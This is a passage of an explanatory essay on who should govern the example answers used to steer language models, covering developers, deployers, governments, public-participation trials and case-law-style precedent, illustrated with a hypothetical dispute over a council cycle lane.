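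They support this with studies in which people cared about being heard and about whether decision-makers took their needs seriously. In one, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining its rules did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the outcome did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may instead have approved of the algorithm because they tried the alternatives and saw that none was better.

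Being affected by a decision is a strong reason to be heard, but it is less clear that being affected gives anyone the deciding vote. The shopkeeper and the cyclist are both affected and want opposite things. It is also unclear who should be included, since commuters from the next town use the street every day but cannot vote for the council. Wielinga and Buijsman don't think a majority vote would be enough in any case, because a majority can consider a minority's interests without letting the minority speak for itself.

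Consultation can also burden people from an overlooked group, who may have to explain their lives repeatedly, mostly for the benefit of whoever owns the system. Besides payment, Wielinga and Buijsman suggest recording what participants said so that others can check whether it had any effect, and involving them more in governing a system than in designing it. The wheelchair user from Harbour Street might reasonably prefer to spend an hour a month reviewing the assistant's answers, with the power to send one back, rather than a week writing examples without pay.

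### Deployers and users

Deployers know the setting and users know what they want, so both have a claim to adapt the model. Developers already allow this within limits. Neumann and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which the developer sets rules that nobody below can override, the deployer adds instructions for its own service, and the user's preferences rank lowest. The developer then doesn't have to decide local questions, such as how each town should discuss its streets.

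The council has local knowledge, but it also has its own interests. If it has already voted for the cycle lane, it may want examples that defend the decision, and residents may mistake the assistant for a neutral source. A council is entitled to argue for its policy, but it should do so openly, as it would in a leaflet with its name on the front.

Users seem to have the best claim when an answer concerns only themselves. Someone who has lost a parent and wants words of faith can judge what they need better than any panel. The claim weakens once other people are involved. A resident who wants to hear that cyclists are a menace could have an assistant that always agrees, but cyclists would have reason to object, and so would anyone who thinks neighbours should share the same facts. A sensible limit would let users choose tone, depth and the viewpoint they want explained, but not change the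 facts or remove other people's protection from abuse.

There are also practical limits. Some studies in Neumann and colleagues' review found that models follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than values that users specify. People working at one layer may also be unable to see the instructions above or below it, so the council could be blamed for a refusal that the developer had built in.

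### Governments

An elected government can claim a mandate that no developer has, and it can change the law when voluntary efforts fail. But it is also a party to many of the disputes it would be settling. The United States and China illustrate both points in very different ways.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It restricts federal agencies to language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that fails to correct a breach can lose its contract and have to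 pay for the model's removal.

The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Americans disagree about whether systemic racism exists, and in what sense. A developer whose example explained the concept sympathetically would have reason to worry about its federal contracts, while one whose example dismissed it might not.

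The later guidance is worded more even-handedly. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued 11 December, restates the second principle without the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. New solicitations for language models must include terms on both principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply a usage policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. Agencies may also request system prompts, bias test results and details of any changes made to satisfy another government. Neither list includes the examples themselves. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

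The policy was still expanding in late 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, published a draft AI contract clause on 6 March and a revision on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the revision, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then incorporated some of the public comments and issued its policy without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the date it took effect. Four days later, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*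 (Harper, 2026) reported a memo to the Defense Department's acquisition leaders supporting the two principles. The December 2025 guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

In the order's defence, the government is acting as a customer, and any customer may refuse a product it considers slanted. The order also says that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate what private models do. But few customers are this large, and a developer may find it cheaper to train one model to suit the government than to maintain two. The purchasing rule would then affect the answers that everyone else receives.

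China regulates both the content that generative AI services produce and the annotation used to develop their models. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power, among other prohibitions. A provider that uses annotation in developing its model must write clear, specific and workable rules for it, train the annotators and check samples of their work. A national standard on the security of annotation for generative AI took effect on 1 November 2025.

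Clear instructions and spot checks are good practice anywhere. But in Coyne's terms, the Chinese rules make annotators on political questions an extension of the state. The rules leave no doubt about who decides, but they give people who reject the official answer no way to contest it. That seriously weakens any claim to settle questions on which reasonable people differ.

Elections reduce this problem but don't remove it. A newly elected government could replace the American order with one that named a different dogma, and developers would have to revise their examples to match. Governments have a better claim to set the procedure for settling contested examples than to settle them. They could, for instance, require disclosure or a right of appeal.

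### Which disputes could evidence settle?

Several of these disagreements are at least partly about facts, so good evidence ought to move both sides. Researchers could test whether clearer instructions make annotators agree more, whether clinicians' examples improve patients' outcomes, whether paid panels attract people who never attend meetings, and whether federal purchasing rules change the models sold to everyone else.

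Other disagreements are about legitimacy, which evidence cannot settle. They include how far owning a model entitles a company to shape public debate, whether a majority may bind a minority on Harbour Street, and whether a commuter from the next town deserves a vote. If someone objects that a handful of employees decide for millions of people, proof that the employees decide well will not satisfy them.

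The two kinds are easy to confuse, because people who dislike a decision tend to attack both its accuracy and the decision-maker's right to make it. Suppose the shopkeepers complain that the assistant plays down their losses. If they mean that its figures are wrong, the council should check the figures rather than hold a vote. If they accept the figures but object that an officer decided how prominently to mention them, they are asking for a say in the example, and the council has to decide whether to give them one.

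## What happened when the public helped write them?

Since 2023, several organisations have asked outsiders to help write the principles, prompts and examples that steer a model. Participants produced usable material, and in the best-controlled trial it changed the model's behaviour. But the organisers usually made the final decision, and most of their methods for combining contributions favoured points of agreement. This approach suits routine examples better than contested ones.

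### Voting on principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had a sample of Americans write a constitution for a chatbot. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because they depended on the company's demographic tools. They also turned away people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

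Participants used Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with one another's short statements. Participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything.

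To choose among the rest, software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then scored each statement for what Polis calls group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

With two groups, a statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one support a statement, about 69% of all participants are in favour, but the score is only 0.27. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. This cutoff gave the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's.

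*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because the score protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. Wheelchair users scattered across both groups could all reject a statement and barely lower its score. A bigger problem for contested examples is that the process excludes disputed statements. A statement that street safety matters more than trade would probably miss the cutoff, and so would its opposite, leaving the model with no guidance on Harbour Street.

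The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." They then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used, the public's or Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

Both models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. It more often declined to give political opinions, but it was more willing to answer factual questions that some people treat as controversial. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the evidence shows it was real, while the other model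 refused to answer. An assistant trained this way would probably give the collision figures for Harbour Street but decline to recommend anything.

The researchers changed only the constitution, so this is good evidence that the public's words affected the model. It is weaker evidence that the model follows any particular principle, because Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly and wrote prompts like the moon-landing question specifically to bring out differences. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution. Participants also had no say in which principle should prevail when two conflict, because the researchers left that to the model.

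### Looking for shared values

A model can interpret a word like "helpful" in many ways. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a proposal that won a grant from OpenAI, makes this complaint about constitutions and adds that they are too short to cover everything people bring to a chatbot. It would instead collect values for one kind of request at a time:

1. A participant reads a contentious request to ChatGPT and says what the model should consider in answering. A chatbot then interviews the participant and writes a value card, a short description of the underlying value, until the participant is satisfied with it.
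2. The participant sees the card next to other people's and picks the values that would be wise to consider for this request.
3. The participant judges whether somebody else's value is more comprehensive, meaning that a model that considered it would no longer need to consider the participant's own.

Each judgment in the third step adds an arrow from one card to another. The cards, votes and arrows together form the moral graph. If Alice thinks Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, the software may count Alice as supporting Carla's value, which she may never have seen. Counting only direct votes has more democratic legitimacy, while following the arrows may find wiser values. Under the proposal, the organisers decide how far the software follows the arrows. A reward model would then learn to score answers by how well they apply the chosen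 values.

The interview would matter most for Harbour Street. It is meant to get past demands that serve one group and find a motive that other people can share. A shopkeeper who wants the assistant to defend the parking might end up with a card about looking after places where neighbours meet. A cyclist could endorse that card too, but it no longer mentions the shopkeeper's income. The proposal warns against using the process to decide who should win and lose. The process might therefore improve how the assistant talks about the street, but it is a poor way to decide whether the assistant should back the lane. The proposal also predates its trial, so it offers a design but no results.

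### Ranking answers

OpenAI has mostly asked people to judge model behaviour rather than draft principles. By February 2025, it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

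Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts whose ideal answer is open to dispute. Every prompt came with four answers. A model had written three of them to represent different opinions, so participants had a more varied choice than annotators usually get. They ranked the answers, explained their rankings and rated ready-made criteria for a good answer. They could also write their own criteria.

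OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches participants' preferences, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preferences, so the rankings could have matched for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

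A reasoning model and a researcher separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, which the automated method missed. The proposals then went through internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the main decisions:

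| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted | It clarified the existing rules |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product work |

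OpenAI thus accepted a clarification but refused or postponed two more substantial changes that many participants had supported. Its reason for the refusal is serious. Someone ranking a single persuasive message has little cause to consider the effects of sending a million, and OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not weigh such consequences when judging answers. But it could have explained this concern to participants and asked them again. It also did not check the final proposals with them, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in the new wording.

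In January 2026 OpenAI released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the same study that keeps more of the disagreement. It has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Participants rated six ready-made criteria per prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add others. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, even contradictory ones. The core version keeps up to four per prompt, chosen to be popular and compatible with each other.

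One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion calls for relevant Islamic context and another for no moral or religious commentary unless the user asks. The core version contains neither criterion, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among participants.

The full version has a less obvious bias towards the ready-made criteria. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each of those was rated only by its author. The formula for scoring a model's answer multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same rating from its author alone. A council that copied this method should show residents' own criteria to other residents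 before scoring anything.

In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they reflect the group's preferences better than those of individual members. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to evaluate models, not to train them.

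### Sharing prompts

The trial closest to the council's situation concerned city streets. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that a public body's default prompts work like policy. They determine which considerations an answer mentions and which trade-offs it presents as acceptable, yet staff, contractors and vendors often pass them to one another without formal review.

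Mushkani's remedy is Prompt Commons, a repository of prompts that a community maintains. Every change creates a new version, so staff can trace an answer to the exact text behind it. Each entry also records which group wrote the prompt, which area it concerns, what value it is meant to promote and what its contributors consented to. The repository can operate in three states:

| State | Who can propose a prompt | What happens before release |
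|---|---|---|
| Open | Any contributor with a verified account | Maintainers remove only spam and unsafe content |
| Curated | The same people | A maintainer checks each prompt against a published list, and the collection has to cover a minimum range of groups and places |
| Veto-enabled | The same people | As in the curated state, but designated organisations that represent affected groups can also quarantine a prompt until a time-limited review records a decision |

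The pilot's checklist banned personal information and required every prompt to state its value openly. For questions that call for public deliberation, it also required at least one counter-prompt. For example, if a parents' group submitted a prompt that put children's safety on Harbour Street first, the council could not release it until somebody submitted one with a different priority.

An earlier version of the paper, *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025), places the pilot in Montréal. Mushkani recruited participants through neighbourhood associations and organisations for disabled people, immigrants, seniors, women and LGBTQ+ people, alongside urban practitioners and a national cultural institution. Participants wrote 443 prompts, which paraphrasing software and other automated steps expanded to 3,317, so about 87% of the final collection was not in participants' own words. Recruitment also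 affected the content. The word "wheelchair" appeared in 7.6% of prompts, while "LGBTQ+" and "Indigenous" each appeared in less than 1.5%.

The test used one chat model and 50 short vignettes about trade-offs in streets and public spaces. For each vignette, the model had to choose one of three options: prioritize cars and parking; prioritize walking, cycling, public transport and accessibility; or compromise. Mushkani compared a prompt by a single author with prompts from each state of the repository. In a fifth condition, the model received six prompts from different groups and was told to identify the conflicts between them and propose a compromise.

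Twelve people, two from each of six groups, then rated how acceptable the answers were for their own group. They did not know which method had produced each answer.

| Source of the prompt | Compromise answers | Mean acceptability, out of 7 | Spread between groups (standard deviation) | Mean time to fix a simulated incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single author | 24% | 4.35 | 0.86 | – |
| Open | 48–52% | – | – | 30.5 hours |
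| Curated | 48–52% | 4.92 | 0.44 | 11.8 hours |
| Curated, with vetoes | 48–52% | 5.48 | 0.66 | 5.6 hours |
| Six prompts combined | 51% | – | – | – |

The number of compromises roughly doubled, from 12 of 50 vignettes to about 25. The 95% confidence intervals are about 14% to 37% and 37% to 63%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the baseline was one author's prompt, and another author's might have produced as many compromises as the shared collection. The open, curated and veto-enabled collections produced almost the same number of compromises as each other, so neither curation nor vetoes can explain the increase.

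Curation and vetoes may have done more to make the answers acceptable. Mean acceptability was highest with vetoes, although ratings from different groups were closer together under curation alone. The raters were seniors, women, disabled people, LGBTQ+ people, and members of ethnic and religious minorities. Nobody rated the answers on behalf of shopkeepers or drivers, so the result doesn't show that both sides of a dispute like Harbour Street would be happier with the answers.

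More compromise is also not always an improvement. Mushkani treats the rate as a description rather than a goal, and notes that a model helping with emergencies should probably compromise less. The 2025 version called compromise answers "neutral", and Mushkani was right to drop the word, because keeping half the parking is itself a policy. The category also included postponing a decision, which on Harbour Street would leave all the parking in place.

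The repair times come from a simulation with 50 invented incidents for each state, so they reflect the workflow's own assumptions and don't measure how fast a real city would respond. Mushkani presents the whole pilot as an illustration and lists results that would count against the idea, including negligible changes in the model's answers, no improvement in tracing them, or slower repairs. Critics may also argue that a local prompt shouldn't sway a well-trained model much. It did in the pilot, but the pilot used only one model, and others may respond differently.

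The council could keep its in-context examples in the same kind of repository, with the same checklist and vetoes. The measured effects carry over less easily, because the participants wrote prompts that averaged 23 words and described urban scenes and values. A resident can write "put wheelchair access first" in a few seconds, but a full sample answer about Harbour Street takes much longer to write, and its priorities are harder to see. Community groups might approve it without noticing what the model would learn from it. Mushkani's veto applies to harmful outputs as well as prompts, so a group that missed a problem in the text could still object to the result.

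Vetoes work less well for fine-tuning, where withdrawing an example changes nothing until somebody retrains the model. Community groups would need to review those examples before training starts.

### Writing the examples

*Fine-Tuning as Repair* (Dal Molin and Rowe, 2026) went further by involving the public in making the training examples. The researchers built a set on gender bias with 65 participants and used it to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another 19 participants then tested the model by interacting with it. Using different people for the test was sensible, since those who helped make the examples might read their own intentions into the model's answers.

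Dal Molin appears to describe the same set in *Emerging realities and imaginaries in a participatory fine-tuning dataset*. It contains 105 prompts answered with short stories and credits 84 participants, which matches the total of the 65 authors and 19 testers. The programme for the Scottish AI Summit's *Workshop* on bias gives an idea of Dal Molin's participatory methods. Groups prompt an open model, do a scoring exercise and then design stories.

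A set of 105 examples is small, though LIMA learned to handle many sensitive requests from far fewer. Dal Molin and Rowe present their work as a proof of concept. Nineteen testers are enough to find serious failures but too few to establish how much less biased a model has become.

Dal Molin also observes that the stories reflect both what participants wanted a model to write and what they thought it could plausibly write, so someone who expects chatbots to be bland may write a bland answer. The council could reduce this problem by first asking residents how a fair-minded neighbour would explain the Harbour Street dispute, and mentioning AI only later.

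### Cost, numbers and turnout

Reviewing a small example set need not cost much. In OpenAI's study, an average of 16.7 people reviewed each of 986 prompts, making about 16,500 reviews. If each review took five minutes, the total was nearly 1,400 hours. At the same pace, 17 residents could each review 50 contested examples in a little over four hours. At £15 an hour, the council would pay just over £1,000 for about 71 hours of work. Recruitment, moderation and fact-checking might well cost more than that.

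How much a small sample matters depends on the task. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure the size of a majority to within about three percentage points. But if one person in 50 uses a wheelchair, the sample will include only about 20 wheelchair users. Two raters per group, as in Montréal, are far too few to establish what a group thinks, but they may be enough to catch a mistake that other reviewers would miss.

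Self-selection is harder to fix. Huang and colleagues did the most to address it by matching their sample to the population, but people who take online surveys and already know about generative AI may differ from those who do neither. Mushkani's community organisations could reach people a survey company would miss. But they tend to bring their own members, and Mushkani warns that well-resourced groups could take over a commons while claiming to speak for the community.

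The curated state partly solves this problem because it requires a minimum contribution from different groups and areas. The local cycling club could submit 50 prompts about Harbour Street but couldn't fill the collection on its own. However, somebody has to decide which groups to include, and if they overlook shopkeepers, the rule doesn't help them.

### The last word

Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, describes nearly two decades of helping local governments involve residents. In Gordon's experience, officials reliably hold meetings and collect people's views, then show little inclination to act on them. An organisation could treat public contributions to an example set the same way, so it matters what participants controlled.

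| Trial or proposal | What participants controlled | What the organisers controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Most of the statements, and which ones reached the cutoff | Moderation, the cutoff, the final wording and any use of the model |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | The values for each request and the links between them | The requests, the interviewing chatbot and how far votes travel along the arrows |
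| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | Rankings, reasons and some of the criteria | The prompts, the answers and every change to the Model Spec |
| Prompt Commons | The original prompts and, through some organisations, the power to suspend a release | The checklist, the automated expansion and the choice of organisations with a veto |
| Dal Molin and Rowe | Sample prompts and answers | The topic, the model and the training |

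Huang and colleagues gave up more control than OpenAI did. They set their cutoff by counting ideas rather than choosing the ones they liked, then trained a model on the result. But deferring to the public was easy for them because the model was an experiment. Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution it published in 2026 for the Claude models people use. OpenAI describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, but if a company can set aside the results, the public has influence rather than control.

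Prompt Commons gives residents' organisations a temporary veto they can use without the council's agreement, which makes it the best answer here to consultation without power. But whoever conducts the review still decides, and if that is the officer who wrote the example, residents gain only a delay and a written reply. If the traders' association and the cycling club each had a permanent veto, they could block every answer about Harbour Street, and the assistant would fall back on whatever its developer had taught it. The council could avoid both outcomes by sending disputed vetoes to a representative panel and agreeing in advance to accept its decision.

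Any such panel needs to know what people disagreed about. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that AI summaries of public input should preserve disagreement, be clearly connected to decisions, and let people trace them back to what they said and challenge them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that countries building their own models mark each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. The council could mark its examples the same way. The assistant would still need an answer about Harbour Street, but staff would know not to treat the current answer as the town's agreed view. They could send the example back to the panel when residents' opinions changed.

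## Can examples be governed like case law?

Examples can be governed partly like case law. Courts give reasons, follow earlier decisions and sometimes overrule them, and curators could settle contested examples in the same way. It is less certain that a chatbot would follow those decisions as a judge would. The main experiment on the idea tested comment moderation and toxicity ratings, not answers to users.

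A precedent is a past decision that guides later ones on similar facts. Suppose a residents' panel decides that the council's assistant should set out both sides of the dispute over the Harbour Street cycle lane and recommend nothing, because councillors have not voted yet. The curator can apply that precedent to Mill Lane, where another cycle lane awaits a vote. Councillors approved the Station Road scheme last year, so the curator can distinguish that case, which means showing that the precedent doesn't apply because a relevant fact differs. If a later panel decides that residents deserve a recommendation even before a vote, it overrules the precedent. An outvoted panel member can write a dissent explaining why they disagree.

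### How much do principles leave open?

Curators need such decisions because written principles leave many questions open. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call annotators' latitude to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion". In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety are all sensible aims, but an annotator who cares most about reducing anxiety may choose a reassuring answer, while one who cares most about expertise may choose an answer that sends the user straight to a doctor.

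To measure this latitude, they applied the 21 example statements from the Collective Constitutional AI trial to two public datasets of human preference comparisons. GPT-4o judged separately for each statement which of the two answers in a pair fitted it better. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two statements favoured different answers. In the rest, either all the statements that applied favoured the same answer or no statement favoured either one.

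For the conflicts, they calculated how often an annotator sided with one principle, *c*, over another, *c′*:

$$PS_{c>c'} = \Pr(\text{annotator picks the answer that fits } c \mid c \text{ and } c' \text{ conflict})$$

No principle scored 1 against every rival, as one that always won would have. In Anthropic's dataset, which focused on avoiding harm, annotators most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often favored helpfulness, obedience and free speech. But this order was only a tendency, so a fixed ranking of principles would not have reproduced the annotators' choices.

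When the principles all agreed, people still departed from them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The annotators were not working from those 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misread some of them. An annotator might have been careless or noticed something no principle covered. The datasets contain only the choices, so nobody can tell which, and Buyl and colleagues call for datasets that also record the reasons.

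### What does a case add to a principle?

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo argues that cases give abstract words a more predictable meaning. A model told to be fair has to infer the word's meaning from how people used it in the training data, while decided cases show what the curators meant by it.

Cases may also be easier to agree on than principles. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observes that people can often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, without sharing any deeper principle. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. A shopkeeper and a cyclist might both accept that the assistant should recommend nothing before councillors vote. The shopkeeper may distrust the council, and the cyclist may think elected people should decide. The panel can record only the narrow reason, that councillors have not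 voted.

Using examples would keep some of the questions that a public vote on principles tends to drop, because residents who reject each other's principles could still agree on several sample answers about particular streets.

### Building a case repository

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a way to produce such cases in quantity and tried out part of it on requests for legal advice. The full method has five steps:

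1. **Collect seed cases.** The researchers gathered 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American users, which shows advertisements and sells user data, asks what the company's legal strategy should include.
2. **Ask experts which facts matter.** Twenty legal experts met in six online workshops. They considered five kinds of response: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer citing facts, and a follow-up question. They then discussed what made a response appropriate. For the game company, the relevant facts included where it operated, what data it collected and whether children played.
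3. **Generate variants.** GPT-4 received a seed case, one of the experts' dimensions and the number of variants to write. For the advertisers' handling of data, it wrote three: the advertisers collect none, they collect some but keep it to themselves, or they collect it and share it with the company.
4. **Ask the public.** Crowd workers rate each kind of response to each case from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, for likely harm to themselves and for likely harm to other people who ask the same thing. They can also correct a variant that makes no sense.
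5. **Give the cases to a model.** When a new question arrives, the model uses similar cases to decide how to respond.

Feng and colleagues carried out the first two steps and showed examples of the third. They described the design of the public task but reported no judgments from it, and they did not test whether a model behaved better with the repository. Caputo, who wrote the essay in spring 2024 and has since begun working with the team, noted that nobody had yet used the method to train a model.

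The second step is the most open to dispute, because the experts' choice of dimensions determines which differences the public gets to judge. If traffic engineers chose the dimensions for Harbour Street, GPT-4 might vary the width of the road and the number of collisions, but never the age of the shops' customers. Caputo would remove the experts from this step and have a model generate cases from principles the public has chosen. But lawyers know that an extra privacy law can apply when children are present, and most of the public probably doesn't. It would be safer to let both groups propose dimensions.

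### Do precedents work better than rules?

In the most direct test, *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), two members of the same team asked people and language models to predict how a particular group would judge a social media post. Some predictions were about whether a Reddit community would keep or remove a comment, and others were about how toxic people with certain experiences would find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the predictions against the groups' actual judgments, which they already knew.

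In one condition, the person or model read the written guidelines and then decided. In the other, software fetched the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. The person or model marked each as a precedent or as not applicable, and the outcomes of the precedents determined the decision.

| Group whose judgments they had to match | Gain in accuracy over guidelines, people | Gain, language models |
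|---|---|---|
| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| People who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

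These large gains depended on the precedents being binding. Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants to make their own final decisions after reviewing the past cases. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not detectably more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. The exception was AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were 20 points more accurate.

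An in-context example is closer to the free version, because nothing forces the assistant's conclusion to match the sample answers. Chen and Zhang could not test free decisions with language models because the cases would not all fit in the prompt. Current models can take in far more text, so researchers could now run that test.

The scoring also favoured precedent because the past cases and the correct answers came from the same groups, so a method that copied past judgments was likely to do well. This is the right measure for a moderator who wants to apply a community's standards consistently, but it doesn't show whether those standards are good or whether the method could handle a dispute the community had never faced.

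### Sample answers in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec already combines rules with cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law to settle situations its drafters did not foresee. Beneath its rules, the Spec gives pairs of compliant and non-compliant answers, usually to hard requests near the boundary between compliance and non-compliance. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, the compliant answer starts on the plan, while the other first asks the user to consider the ethics of the business. A short label explains what is wrong with the second answer.

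OpenAI uses few samples and tries to remove irrelevant complications from them. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, criticised an earlier version of the spec for often using "most convenient world" examples. Invented cases carry this risk because a drafter can leave out the awkward fact that makes the question hard, whereas a court has to decide the messy dispute people bring to it.

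A sample can also seem to contradict its rule. Suppose the council's rule is to present both sides of any undecided street scheme, but the sample answer beneath it recommends the Harbour Street lane. The sample may be a mistake, or its author may have thought a committee vote had decided the matter. A model trained on both could follow either. A recorded reason would show which one the author meant.

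OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override to guidelines that a user can override implicitly. Each instruction takes the rank of its section. A rule and the sample beneath it share a section, so the ranking cannot resolve a conflict between them. OpenAI does tell models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and it aims to keep the whole document consistent. When training teaches a model something that contradicts the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. If a sample contradicts its rule, a person would presumably have to correct one or the other in the same way.

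The ranking gives authority to instructions in a message from the deployer, whom OpenAI calls the developer. The assistant's earlier replies have no authority, and neither does quoted text unless an instruction gives it some. If the council's software presents its sample answers as earlier replies, the model will probably still imitate them, but the Spec doesn't require it to. The council should instead state in its own message that the assistant must follow the samples, and explain when they apply.

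### Two ages, and one in between

Suppose a health service runs an assistant, and two users send it the same question about losing weight by fasting one day a week. One says she is 35 and the other says she is 14. A panel of five decides the cases differently.

| User's age | Decision | Recorded reason | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Explain how to do it and who should avoid it | An adult may accept a modest risk to her own health | None |
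| 14 | Give no fasting plan; explain the risks and suggest talking to a parent or doctor | Fasting could harm someone who is still growing | One member: refused teenagers will find worse advice online, so offer practical help with eating well |

Then a 17-year-old who lives alone and works full time asks the same question. If the set contained only the answers given to the 14-year-old and the 35-year-old, the adult treatment could begin at any age from 15 to 35 without contradicting either. A model might treat the 17-year-old like the 14-year-old only because 17 is closer to 14 than to 35.

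The recorded reasons narrow the choice. The panel refused the 14-year-old a plan because of her growth, so the curator should ask a clinician whether the same risk exists at 17. The 17-year-old's job and flat are irrelevant to that question, but they would matter a good deal if the panel had instead written that a child cannot be expected to judge the risk alone. So the same two answers can lead to different results in the third case, depending on the reasons behind them.

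Suppose the clinician replies that this user has probably stopped growing. The reason for refusing no longer applies, but she isn't an adult either, so neither precedent settles her case. The dissent is useful here because it describes a middle course that the panel has already discussed, which is to offer practical help with eating well but no fasting plan. If the panel adopts that course, the curator can add a third case with its own reason.

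The dissent also shows that the decision about the 14-year-old was not unanimous. Without the dissent, the refusal in the example set would look as settled as the answer to the 35-year-old. The dissent depends on the claim that teenagers who are refused turn to more dangerous advice, which researchers could check. If they found this to be true, the panel would have a specific reason to overrule itself.

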